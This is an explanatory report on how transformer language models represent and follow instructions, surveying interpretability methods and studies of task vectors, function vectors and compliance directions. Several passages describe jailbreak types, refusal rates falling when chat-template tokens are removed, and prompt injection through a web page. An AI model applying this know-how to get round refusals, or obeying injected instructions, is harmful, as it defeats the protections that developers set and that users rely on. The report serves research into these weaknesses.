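# How language models process instructions internally, and how far this explains jailbreaks

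## What happens inside a language model when it reads a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots run on these models, nearly all of which use a design from 2017 called the transformer. A transformer passes the prompt through a stack of similar layers before producing the first word of the reply.

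When a person types "List three rivers and answer in French", the model converts the request into long lists of numbers, then turns those numbers into a reply using the same arithmetic it would use to continue a novel or a recipe. No engineer wrote specific rules for making lists or answering in French. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts of the arithmetic produce which behaviours. This report covers how models follow instructions and how they refuse them. Refusal matters in practice because developers rely on it to keep models from helping with crimes, and users keep finding prompts that get round it.

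Experimenters have to read and overwrite the numbers inside a model, so they mostly work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models they study have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From text to the next token

Before the model reads a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The software also wraps the prompt in a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into messages and label each speaker. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical layout: a marker that opens the user's message, the instruction, a marker that closes the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

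Each token then becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which the model looks up in a table with one entry per token. That vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A layer adds to it twice:

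x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

next x = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

(The formulas leave out the steps that rescale the vector.) Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers wrote at that position, and a researcher can separate the sum to see what one component added. What an early layer writes stays in the vector until a later layer removes it.

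The attention half of a layer consists of attention heads, units that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and the vectors at all positions so far by another matrix to get "keys". A query and a key that point in the same direction give a high score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. In the example, a head working at the last position could put most of its weight on "French" and carry information about French to that position. Elhage and colleagues point out that different matrices determine which positions a head takes information from and what information it takes.

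The feed-forward half processes each position separately. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a kind of dictionary. Each neuron has a pattern that it compares with the incoming vector, and a second vector that it adds when the match is good. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. These layers have been hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress on them than on attention heads.

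After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Voici" has the highest probability, the software appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The reply grows one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the reply so far.

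### Where the instruction ends

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "List" contains no information about "French", which comes later. The first position with access to the whole instruction is its last token, here "French". The template tokens that close the user's message and open the reply come next, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the last of these. Most of the findings in this field concern either the last instruction token or the last template token.

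The template tokens that follow the instruction are the same for every request, but removing them can make a model refuse less often. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models harmful requests with and without these tokens. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct 7B, and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model may not form its refusal until it has processed the template. The drop could also come in part from the odd format, since chat models rarely see a request without the tokens that normally follow it. All three models still refused most of the requests without these tokens, so refusal does not depend entirely on them.

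Template positions are also useful to researchers because the vector at the last word of an instruction holds a lot of information about the instruction's subject matter. *COSMIC* (2025), a study of how to locate refusal in a model's activations, uses the last five template positions because they hold less of the request's content and more information about what the model is about to output.

### Training a model to answer and to refuse

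A base model is trained only to predict text. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this training alone lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. This training doesn't make the model reliably helpful. A base model given "List three rivers and answer in French" may well respond with more exam questions, because such a text might continue that way. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model answer requests. Developers show the model many requests with good replies, usually inside the chat template, and adjust its parameters to make such replies more probable. Afterwards a user can set the format, tone or length of an answer just by asking.

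Developers use the same training methods to teach a model to refuse. Over several rounds, they reward helpful replies to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. The refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and many experiments detect a refusal by searching the reply for those phrases. This test is easy to run but crude, since a reply can contain none of the phrases and still be harmless. Arditi and colleagues therefore also use a second model to classify whether the reply is unsafe. Training can also go too far, so that chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions like "How to kill the lights in my room?"

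A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The main types are persona framing (asking the model to play a character), rewriting the request in persuasive or innocent terms, obfuscation such as codes or unusual languages, and optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a search program finds by trial and error and adds to the request. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model complies. This rate needs a baseline, because some models sometimes comply without any attack. Arditi and colleagues report that, on a standard set of 159 harmful requests, three Llama-2 chat models answered between 0% and 0.5% of the plain requests, and three Qwen chat models answered between 7% and 9.5%.

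Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source as if a trusted party had written them. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the page contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, and the assistant follows it. Even if the instruction is harmless, the assistant has made a mistake by following instructions from a document it was only asked to summarise.

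### Reading a model's activations

An activation is the set of numbers at some point in the calculation, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The simplest way to study activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from them. For example, a researcher can train a probe on labelled activations to distinguish prompts that ask for French from prompts that do not. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. A vector that summarises a whole prompt will contain much that has no effect on the reply, and a probe can detect this as easily as the information that matters.

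Difference in means is an even simpler method. It takes the average activation over prompts that have some property, subtracts the average over prompts that lack it, and treats the result as a direction, a line in activation space along which one can measure the property:

r = mean(with) − mean(without), and direction d = r / length of r

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for prompts that include "answer in French" and (1, −1) for the same prompts without it. The difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing the difference by its length gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). An activation's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. A new activation of (3, 1) therefore has a score of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The average with the instruction has a score of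 5.2 and the average without it has a score of 0.2, so the new score is slightly more than halfway from the average without the instruction to the average with it.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this for 19 language instructions and 12 format instructions, using activations at the last token of the input. They then checked which output tokens each direction made more likely. For German, these included German words such as "die" and "im", but for Urdu they included "Islam" and "Pakistan", and for Hindi "Indian" and "raj".

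Those lists show a weakness of the method: a difference in means captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including unintended associations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in Qwen3-1.7B, for replies where the model hedges because it lacks the answer. The difference in means reflected the question's topic and how recent its subject was, while a probe's direction matched the opening words of a hedge more closely.

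### Changing activations

Probes and differences in means can only reveal correlations. To learn whether a direction affects the reply, researchers have to alter the model's computation and see what changes.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the example, adding twice the direction to (3, 1) gives (4.6, 2.2), and the score rises from 3.0 to 5.0. If the model now answers in French without being asked to, the direction has a causal effect. A sensible control is to add a vector of the same length that points elsewhere. Adding twice (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the direction, gives (1.8, 2.6), and the score stays at 3.0.

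Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran this test on the choice between English and Chinese, using a direction from a related statistical method instead of a difference in means. Without a push, the small model Qwen 3.5-2B produced no Chinese in response to English prompts. With a push along the language direction at layer 18 of 24, 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. The contrast with random pushes was less clear in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where random pushes in the late layers also shifted the language somewhat. In both models, a push at the last layer mostly produced repetitive nonsense.

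Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. It does not show whether the model normally relies on that direction, or whether the behaviour amounts to following the instruction. *Translation Heads* (2026) steered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model towards translating English into French, using only the 1% of attention heads most tied to the output language. The model wrote French, but often not a translation of the sentence. Steering only the heads tied to translation preserved the sentence's meaning but did not produce French. Different components can therefore handle different parts of a simple instruction.

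The score on a direction is also a poor guide to how much of an instruction that direction carries. When Stolfo and colleagues added their vectors to prompts that did not state the instruction, the share of replies that followed it rose from about 10% to about 30%, compared with 60% to 90% when the prompt stated the instruction. Output language may be an unusually easy case. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of ways to set the language of a reply, steering with a difference in means beat prompting for most languages. It also beat steering with directions from probes, which are sometimes preferred for being cleaner. The direction that controls a model best is therefore not necessarily the one that isolates a concept best.

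Ablation works the other way round. It removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the activation's own score times the direction:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

For (3, 1) this gives (3, 1) − 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8), which scores zero. To ablate a whole component such as an attention head, researchers replace its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model.

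If a behaviour disappears when an experimenter removes part of a model, something in the behaviour depended on that part, though the model may also have failed because the edit left it in a state that never occurs in normal use. If the behaviour survives, the part may still matter. Some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The result also depends on the layer. When Srivastav removed the language direction while Qwen was answering Chinese prompts, removal in the early or middle layers left the output at its usual 89% Chinese, but removal at the last layer cut it to 17.6%. A plausible explanation is that attention heads in later layers can retrieve the language from the prompt again.

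Activation patching, the most controlled of these tests, copies activations from one run into another to see what they cause. For example, a researcher runs the model on "List three rivers and answer in French" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the same prompt with "German" in place of "French", but overwrites the output of one attention head with the saved version. If the reply shifts towards French, that head carries information about which language to use. Because the prompts differ only in the language named, the test does not identify components that deal with rivers or lists. It would also miss a component that registers only that the user named some language.

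Copying a component's activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it, and copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one won't bring it back, and if either component is enough, breaking only one won't remove it. An experiment that copies in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism, and results from either direction hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

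All these methods need a researcher who already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for properties without one. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a long list a of mostly zero entries and to rebuild x from that list. Zhang and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in a)

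Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets how heavily training penalises non-zero entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction, called a feature, which may respond to something a person can name, such as French text. The method is good at proposing candidate features, but the reconstruction is imperfect and the names come from people who look at examples. A feature's response to French text is also only a correlation until someone tests its effect by steering or ablating it. In the *CLaS-Bench* comparison, directions from sparse autoencoders controlled the output language less well than a difference in means did.

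### Induction heads, the first well-known circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The standard example comes from models with only two layers. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a model predicts "sat". Elhage and colleagues found that a head in the first layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer, which they named an induction head, searches for a position with that record, finds "sat" and raises its probability. The same two steps will continue a repeated string of random tokens, so they don't depend on what the words mean.

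Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that this mechanism, in looser forms, accounts for most in-context learning in models of every size. They followed 34 models through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They had causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, where removing induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads appear at the same stage of training at which in-context learning suddenly improves, and they acknowledged that this could have another explanation. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported interventions on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Preventing 1% of the induction heads from attending in their usual pattern hurt performance about as much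 as removing those heads.

Few claims about larger models have support of that kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, considers evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Circuits that pass on the original prompts can fail on new ones. Griffiths and colleagues mention a well-known circuit that works out who receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" but breaks when the sentence structure changes slightly.

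### Two disputes

Induction heads explain how a model continues a pattern already in its prompt. An instruction such as "Answer in French" contains no French to copy, and researchers disagree about how a model represents and carries out such an instruction. Some think it compresses the task into a compact internal state. The best-known example is the function vector, which is built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Others report a single internal signal that marks whether the model will comply with an instruction. A third group doubts that any general mechanism exists and thinks the model applies many separate skills as it writes.

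The other dispute is over why jailbreaks succeed. One account is that they suppress a refusal signal, which researchers measure along a refusal direction. In another, recognising harm is separate from refusing, so a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. A third is that the attack draws the model's attention away from the harmful part of the request, or gets the model to begin its reply by agreeing, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening.

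## The view that an instruction is stored as a compact internal state

One account of instruction following is that a model compresses an instruction into a vector soon after reading it, and that this vector then determines how the model handles the rest of the prompt. After "Give the opposite of each word", for example, a position in the residual stream would hold the task, and the model could apply it to any word that came next. Researchers can test this account by copying the vector into a run whose prompt contains no instruction. If the account is right, the model should carry out the task anyway.

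The first evidence came from prompts that contain worked examples instead of instructions. Two groups published it in October 2023.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They proposed that the early layers turn the examples S into a single "task vector" θ, and that the remaining layers apply θ to the query x:

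output for (S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

A transformer's design does not require it to work like this. The last arrow can attend to the examples and the query at every layer, so the model could compare "Corn" directly with "Apple" and "Lime" without forming a summary of the task.

To separate the two stages, Hendel and colleagues ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen layer. This saved vector, the task vector, could not contain anything about the real query, "Corn", because "Corn" was not in the input. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the task vector, so the later layers could use the query and the task vector but not the examples.

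They did this for 18 tasks in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the task vector, they reached only 10–20%. In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the task vector came from a different task, and the model mostly followed the vector. When the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item of a list and the vector came from picking the first, it gave the first item 78% of the time.

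All the answers in these experiments were one token long. Hendel and colleagues also did not explain how a model builds or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain how a model would build such a vector from an instruction, which has no examples to combine.

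### Function vectors

A task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, including whatever else the model has stored there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply the task. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
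2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task and the model usually does worse.
3. Replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from step 1, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

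In symbols, the effect of a head in step 3 is:

effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from 10 of the 448 attention heads. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used 100 of 5,120. To test a vector, they gave the model a prompt containing only a query and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Adding an average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J raised accuracy to only 9.5%, so selecting particular heads made a large difference.

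The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J openings such as "When I think of the word x, it usually means", with a real word in place of x. The model produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

A simpler explanation is that a function vector just makes a certain type of word more likely. The vector for naming capitals, for example, raises the scores of "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that matched each original only on the 100 words it made most likely. Accuracy on antonyms dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%, so those words could not explain the original vector's effect. The drop for capitals was smaller, from 83.2% to 58.1%, so raising the scores of city names may account for much of the effect in that task.

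Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers. A vector that contained the answer should still work there, so they infer that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. They also found that some tasks can be combined by adding and subtracting their vectors. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result was 60% accurate in GPT-J, compared with 32% when the prompt contained ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from examples.

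### Function vectors from written instructions

A model could handle written instructions quite differently from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by adapting the method. They showed a large Llama model examples of about 50 simple tasks and had it write instructions for each, such as "Provide the capital city for the given country". For each smaller model they studied, they kept the five instructions per task that worked best.

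The method also needs an uninformative prompt for comparison, which can't be made by shuffling answers because an instruction has none. Davidson and colleagues used three substitutes of similar length and probability: random-looking token sequences, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The choice could affect which heads the method finds, because an instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, while a Wikipedia passage does not. The three substitutes led to similar sets of heads, and the researchers averaged the results.

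With the extracted vectors and no instruction in the prompt, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors were more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Davidson and colleagues had expected the extraction to fail, because people can word an instruction in so many ways that its representation might be too spread out for a few heads to capture. The representation was in fact more spread out for instructions than for examples, and the top heads for instructions had smaller individual effects than those for examples.

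The heads were mostly different too. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. In the 8-billion-parameter models, 4 were. This overlap is still more than chance would produce. The 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

In most models, adding the example vector and the instruction vector together worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But some of the gain could also come from making a larger change to the model's internal state. Davidson and colleagues tested this by adding the same vector twice, and in some models that worked about as well as combining the two.

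They also built vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other. Heads chosen with instructions still worked fairly well when their outputs came from prompts with examples, but heads chosen with examples usually did worse when their outputs came from prompts with instructions. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, swapping them should reduce performance by about the same amount in either direction.

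Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions do not produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors can detect. They acknowledge that they cannot rule one out, since another method might find it, for instance if different heads write similar information into the residual stream. Their results support the idea that a model can compress an instruction into a vector, but count against the stronger idea that it has one internal code for each task, regardless of how the user presents the task.

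### A vector at the end of the instruction

A function vector comes from the last token of the prompt, when the model has already read the query. It therefore can't show whether the model summarised the instruction before it saw the query. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, ask whether models process instructions "eagerly", as soon as they have read them, or "just in time", when they need them for a query. (Other researchers have argued that task representations form just in time.)

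The study used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers released versions from before and after instruction tuning. The main experiments used pairs of tasks with identical queries. In one pair, the query is an adjective, and the model has to give either its comparative or its antonym, so the correct answers for "cold" are "colder" and "hot". In the other pair, the query is an animal, and the model has to give its typical colour or say whether it can fly. Each task had about 200 queries. Since the query is the same within a pair, any difference between the two correct answers has to come from the instruction.

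Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which was always a punctuation mark. They call these saved representations instruction vectors. They then ran the model on a filler token followed by the query, and replaced the filler token's vector with the instruction vector at one or more layers. The instruction vector can't contain the answer because it comes from a position before the query.

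The main measure of success was reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's list of likely next tokens, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. The patch improved the rank of the right answer, mostly in particular layers. This is causal evidence that the model had summarised at least part of the instruction by the time it reached the instruction's end.

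However, the improvements were small. In the 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning (the first stage of instruction tuning), the best setting with one or two layers raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.14 for antonyms, 0.11 for colours, 0.08 for comparatives and 0.05 for flying. A gain of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten jumped from far down the list to first place, or that a typical answer reached about tenth place. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether the result generalises to four tasks from the BigBench benchmark, including counting objects and spotting sarcasm. In the same model, no setting raised the average reciprocal rank by as much as 0.01 on any of these tasks.

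Function vectors recovered much more of the model's performance, but the two tests are not equivalent. Researchers add a function vector at the position where the model computes its answer, whereas an instruction vector sits at an earlier position, so attention heads have to carry its contents forward. The patch also covers only one or two layers, which leaves the filler's values in the others. The small effect could therefore mean either that the vector holds only part of the instruction or that the patch makes the vector hard for the model to use.

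Bigoulaeva and colleagues also made 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the vector at the end. The probe was more than 98% accurate for all eight tasks, so the vectors contain information that persists when the wording changes. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since instructions about animals contain different words from instructions about adjectives.

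### Superadditivity

The patching experiments also led Bigoulaeva and colleagues to a claim about how layers work together. They found pairs of layers that had a larger effect when patched together than the sum of their separate effects. They call this superadditivity:

f(x and y together) > f(x) + f(y)

Here f is the improvement from a patch, and x and y are the instruction representations at two layers. Suppose, for example, that the right answer ranks 50th when the prompt has no instruction, so its reciprocal rank is 0.02.

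| Layers patched (invented example) | Rank of the right answer | Reciprocal rank | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50th | 0.02 | – |
| Layer 3 | 25th | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Layer 7 | 20th | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Layers 3 and 7 | 4th | 0.25 | 0.23 |

If the effects simply added up, patching both layers would give an improvement of 0.05. It gives 0.23 instead.

Layer 7 has no single importance score, because patching it adds 0.03 on its own and 0.21 once layer 3 is patched. A researcher who patched one layer at a time would find improvements of 0.02 for layer 3 and 0.03 for layer 7, and might conclude that neither matters much. Many methods for finding circuits score each component or connection separately, so they can miss parts that only work in combination. Todd and colleagues' procedure also tests heads one at a time, so it could overlook a head that matters only when another is active.

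Some published results fit this description well. In the 1-billion-parameter base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together improved the flying task by 0.17, while patching any single layer improved it by no more than about 0.05. Other results don't fit it. In the same model, patching layers 6 and 7 improved the colour task by 0.11 and 0.10 separately but by only 0.14 together. In a tuned version, patching layers 0 and 3 together improved the antonym task by 0.07, which is less than patching either one alone (0.10 and 0.11).

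Reciprocal rank can also make effects look superadditive when they are not. Moving the right answer from 50th to 25th place adds 0.02 to its reciprocal rank, but moving it from second to first adds 0.5. Two patches could therefore each add a fixed amount to the right answer's logit and still produce a disproportionate jump in reciprocal rank when combined. For this reason, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measured logits, and they report the same pattern. But on a BigBench task about metaphors, patching layer 0 of the base model raised the logit by 5.49 and patching layer 1 raised it by 4.96, while no pair of layers raised it by more than patching layer 0 alone did.

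They report that superadditivity is statistically significant for all models and tasks, but the test appears to contain an error. For each of 100 samples, it records a 1 if the combined effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects, and a 0 otherwise. The published t-statistics match a comparison of these scores with 50, presumably instead of 0.5. For example, 99 successes in 100 would give −4,901 and a single success would give −4,999, and both values appear in the tables. An average of ones and zeros is always far from 50, so this test would find a significant result whatever the data. The evidence supports superadditivity for some pairs of layers, but not as a general property of instruction vectors. Even a few such pairs are enough to make the results of testing components separately misleading.

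### The claim that the vector selects a circuit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wanted to know what the later layers do with an instruction vector. Because of superadditivity, they avoided patching and developed a way to trace information through a single run of the model.

We can treat a transformer's nonlinear feed-forward layers as linear for a single input. In the simplest case, each neuron is either on or off for that input, so the layer acts as a fixed matrix. Once every step has a fixed matrix, the model's output is a sum of contributions from many paths, each running from one token through the layers to the output. There are far too many paths to examine, so the researchers followed only the position that each head attended to most. They then counted the paths that, taken alone, placed the right answer among the 100 most likely tokens.

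In most cases, more of these paths started at the end of the instruction than at any other token Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined. The exception was the flying task, which has a two-sentence instruction: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most paths in that task started at the first full stop. The first sentence is already a complete instruction, so the researchers take this as further evidence of eager processing. The result depends somewhat on the method. When they followed the two or three positions that each head attended to most, the most common starting point in the antonym task moved to the token before the full stop.

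They then compared which heads were active on paths from the end of the instruction in the antonym and comparative tasks, measuring similarity as the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one. The table gives this similarity for the 1-billion-parameter model after preference tuning, the stage that follows supervised fine-tuning.

| Positions followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
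|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The two tasks used nearly the same heads in the first layers and more varied ones later. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the first layers use a general circuit to build the instruction vector for any task, and that the vector then selects the circuit that handles the query. Given "cold", a vector for "antonym" would select the heads that help produce "hot", and a vector for "comparative" would select those that help produce "colder". This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that a function vector needs later layers to have its effect. It would also explain how a compact vector can be enough for a complicated task, since the vector would only have to identify the task and the later layers would contain the circuits that perform it.

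The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence that the vector exists. The difference between early and middle layers was large when the researchers followed one position per head, but shrank when they followed two or three. Some of the early similarity may also be due to punctuation, because both instructions end in a full stop and so the first layers start from the same token in both tasks.

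Path tracing also involves no intervention, so it shows that different instructions are associated with different later heads, but not that the vector causes the difference. A direct test would replace the antonym vector with the comparative vector during a run and check whether the later heads switch too.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths only in the 1-billion-parameter models, because the larger ones needed too much memory, and they note that larger models may show more elaborate patterns. They also chose simple tasks and placed every instruction before its query, with a clear boundary between the two. Many real requests have no such boundary. In "List three rivers and answer in French", the subject, the number of items and the language are all in one sentence, with no separate query. An experiment that patches a vector from the end of an instruction into a prompt containing only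 the query can't be applied to such a request without changes.

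## The view that one internal signal marks whether instructions are followed

Function vectors and instruction vectors each represent a particular task, such as giving an antonym. Another account holds that a model's activations also carry a general signal of whether the reply will follow an instruction. If a user asked for an answer in French, the signal would have one value when the model was about to answer in French and another when it was about to lapse into English. It would have the same two values for a request to avoid commas, depending on whether the model was about to comply.

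Compliance in this sense is different from answering correctly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured it separately with a score they call instructional accuracy, which counts any answer of the right type. For example, "green" would count as an answer to an instruction to name a crow's typical colour, but "yes" would not. Most of their models scored above 50% on this measure for most tasks.

### A direction that predicts compliance

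In 2024, Heo and colleagues proposed a general internal signal of whether a model will follow instructions, which they called the "instruction-following dimension". They trained linear probes to separate the activations behind successful replies from those behind failures, and the dimension is the direction a probe learns. They labelled the replies using IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains commas. The dimension predicted success from the model's representation of the prompt, before the reply existed. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) describe the dimension as an internal predictor of compliance but dispute the idea of a general signal. Their own probes did little better than chance until the reply had begun.

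A general signal should carry over to new tasks with the same constraints, for example from fitness plans to CVs, and to new types of constraint, for example from avoiding commas to including a keyword. In tests, the dimension carried over well to new tasks but not to new types of constraint. This suggests that each type of constraint has its own signal, independent of the subject matter. It doesn't quite rule out a general signal, because a probe trained on a few types of constraint can learn what is specific to those types and miss something they share.

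Heo and colleagues also moved activations along the direction. This turned some failures into successes, more often than random changes did, without making the replies worse, so the direction has some causal effect. But they found that it was related more closely to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. Perhaps the model processes some wordings better than others, and the probe detects how well it has processed the instruction. Moving the activations would then have a similar effect to wording the prompt better. The direction would still help predict compliance, but it would not be a signal the model uses to mark its own compliance.

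The labels for success are also imperfect. Rocchetti and Ferrara point out that IFEval separates the constraint from the rest of the request, so a reply can count as a success while neglecting what the user wanted. Replies that break an IFEval constraint also tend to be longer than those that satisfy it, so a probe might partly be predicting length. A model can also satisfy a constraint by accident. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes under five constraints and probed it for which ingredients it would avoid. Some of those ingredients would not have been in the dish even without the constraint, so the probe's accuracy overstates how much it detects about the constraint.

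A model's internal state also contains signs that it will do badly for reasons unrelated to constraints. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes at the template tokens after the instruction to predict whether a model would solve a problem. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76, so a single direction did not capture all of the information. If the same is true of compliance, a search for one dimension would find less of the signal in models that reason at length before answering.

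In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo (2025) found that a model's internal state gave somewhat better estimates of uncertainty than other methods. These estimates were still inadequate in more complex cases, and existing methods struggled most when the model made subtle errors. A clear internal signal of compliance ought to help with those errors.

### Vectors for single constraints

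Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each constraint, using the difference in means between prompts with and without it, yet their work is also often cited as evidence for a single signal. They tested constraints on format, length, and words to include or exclude in instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B.

For formats, they set the size of the push, c, separately for each activation x:

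c = z − x · d

Here d is the direction for the constraint and z is the average score along d among prompts that state the constraint. In the earlier two-number example, prompts with "answer in French" had an average score of 5.2 and a new activation had a score of 3.0. A push of 2.2 would raise that score to 5.2. An activation that already scores 5.2 gets no push. Stolfo and colleagues applied the push at one layer and at every token position.

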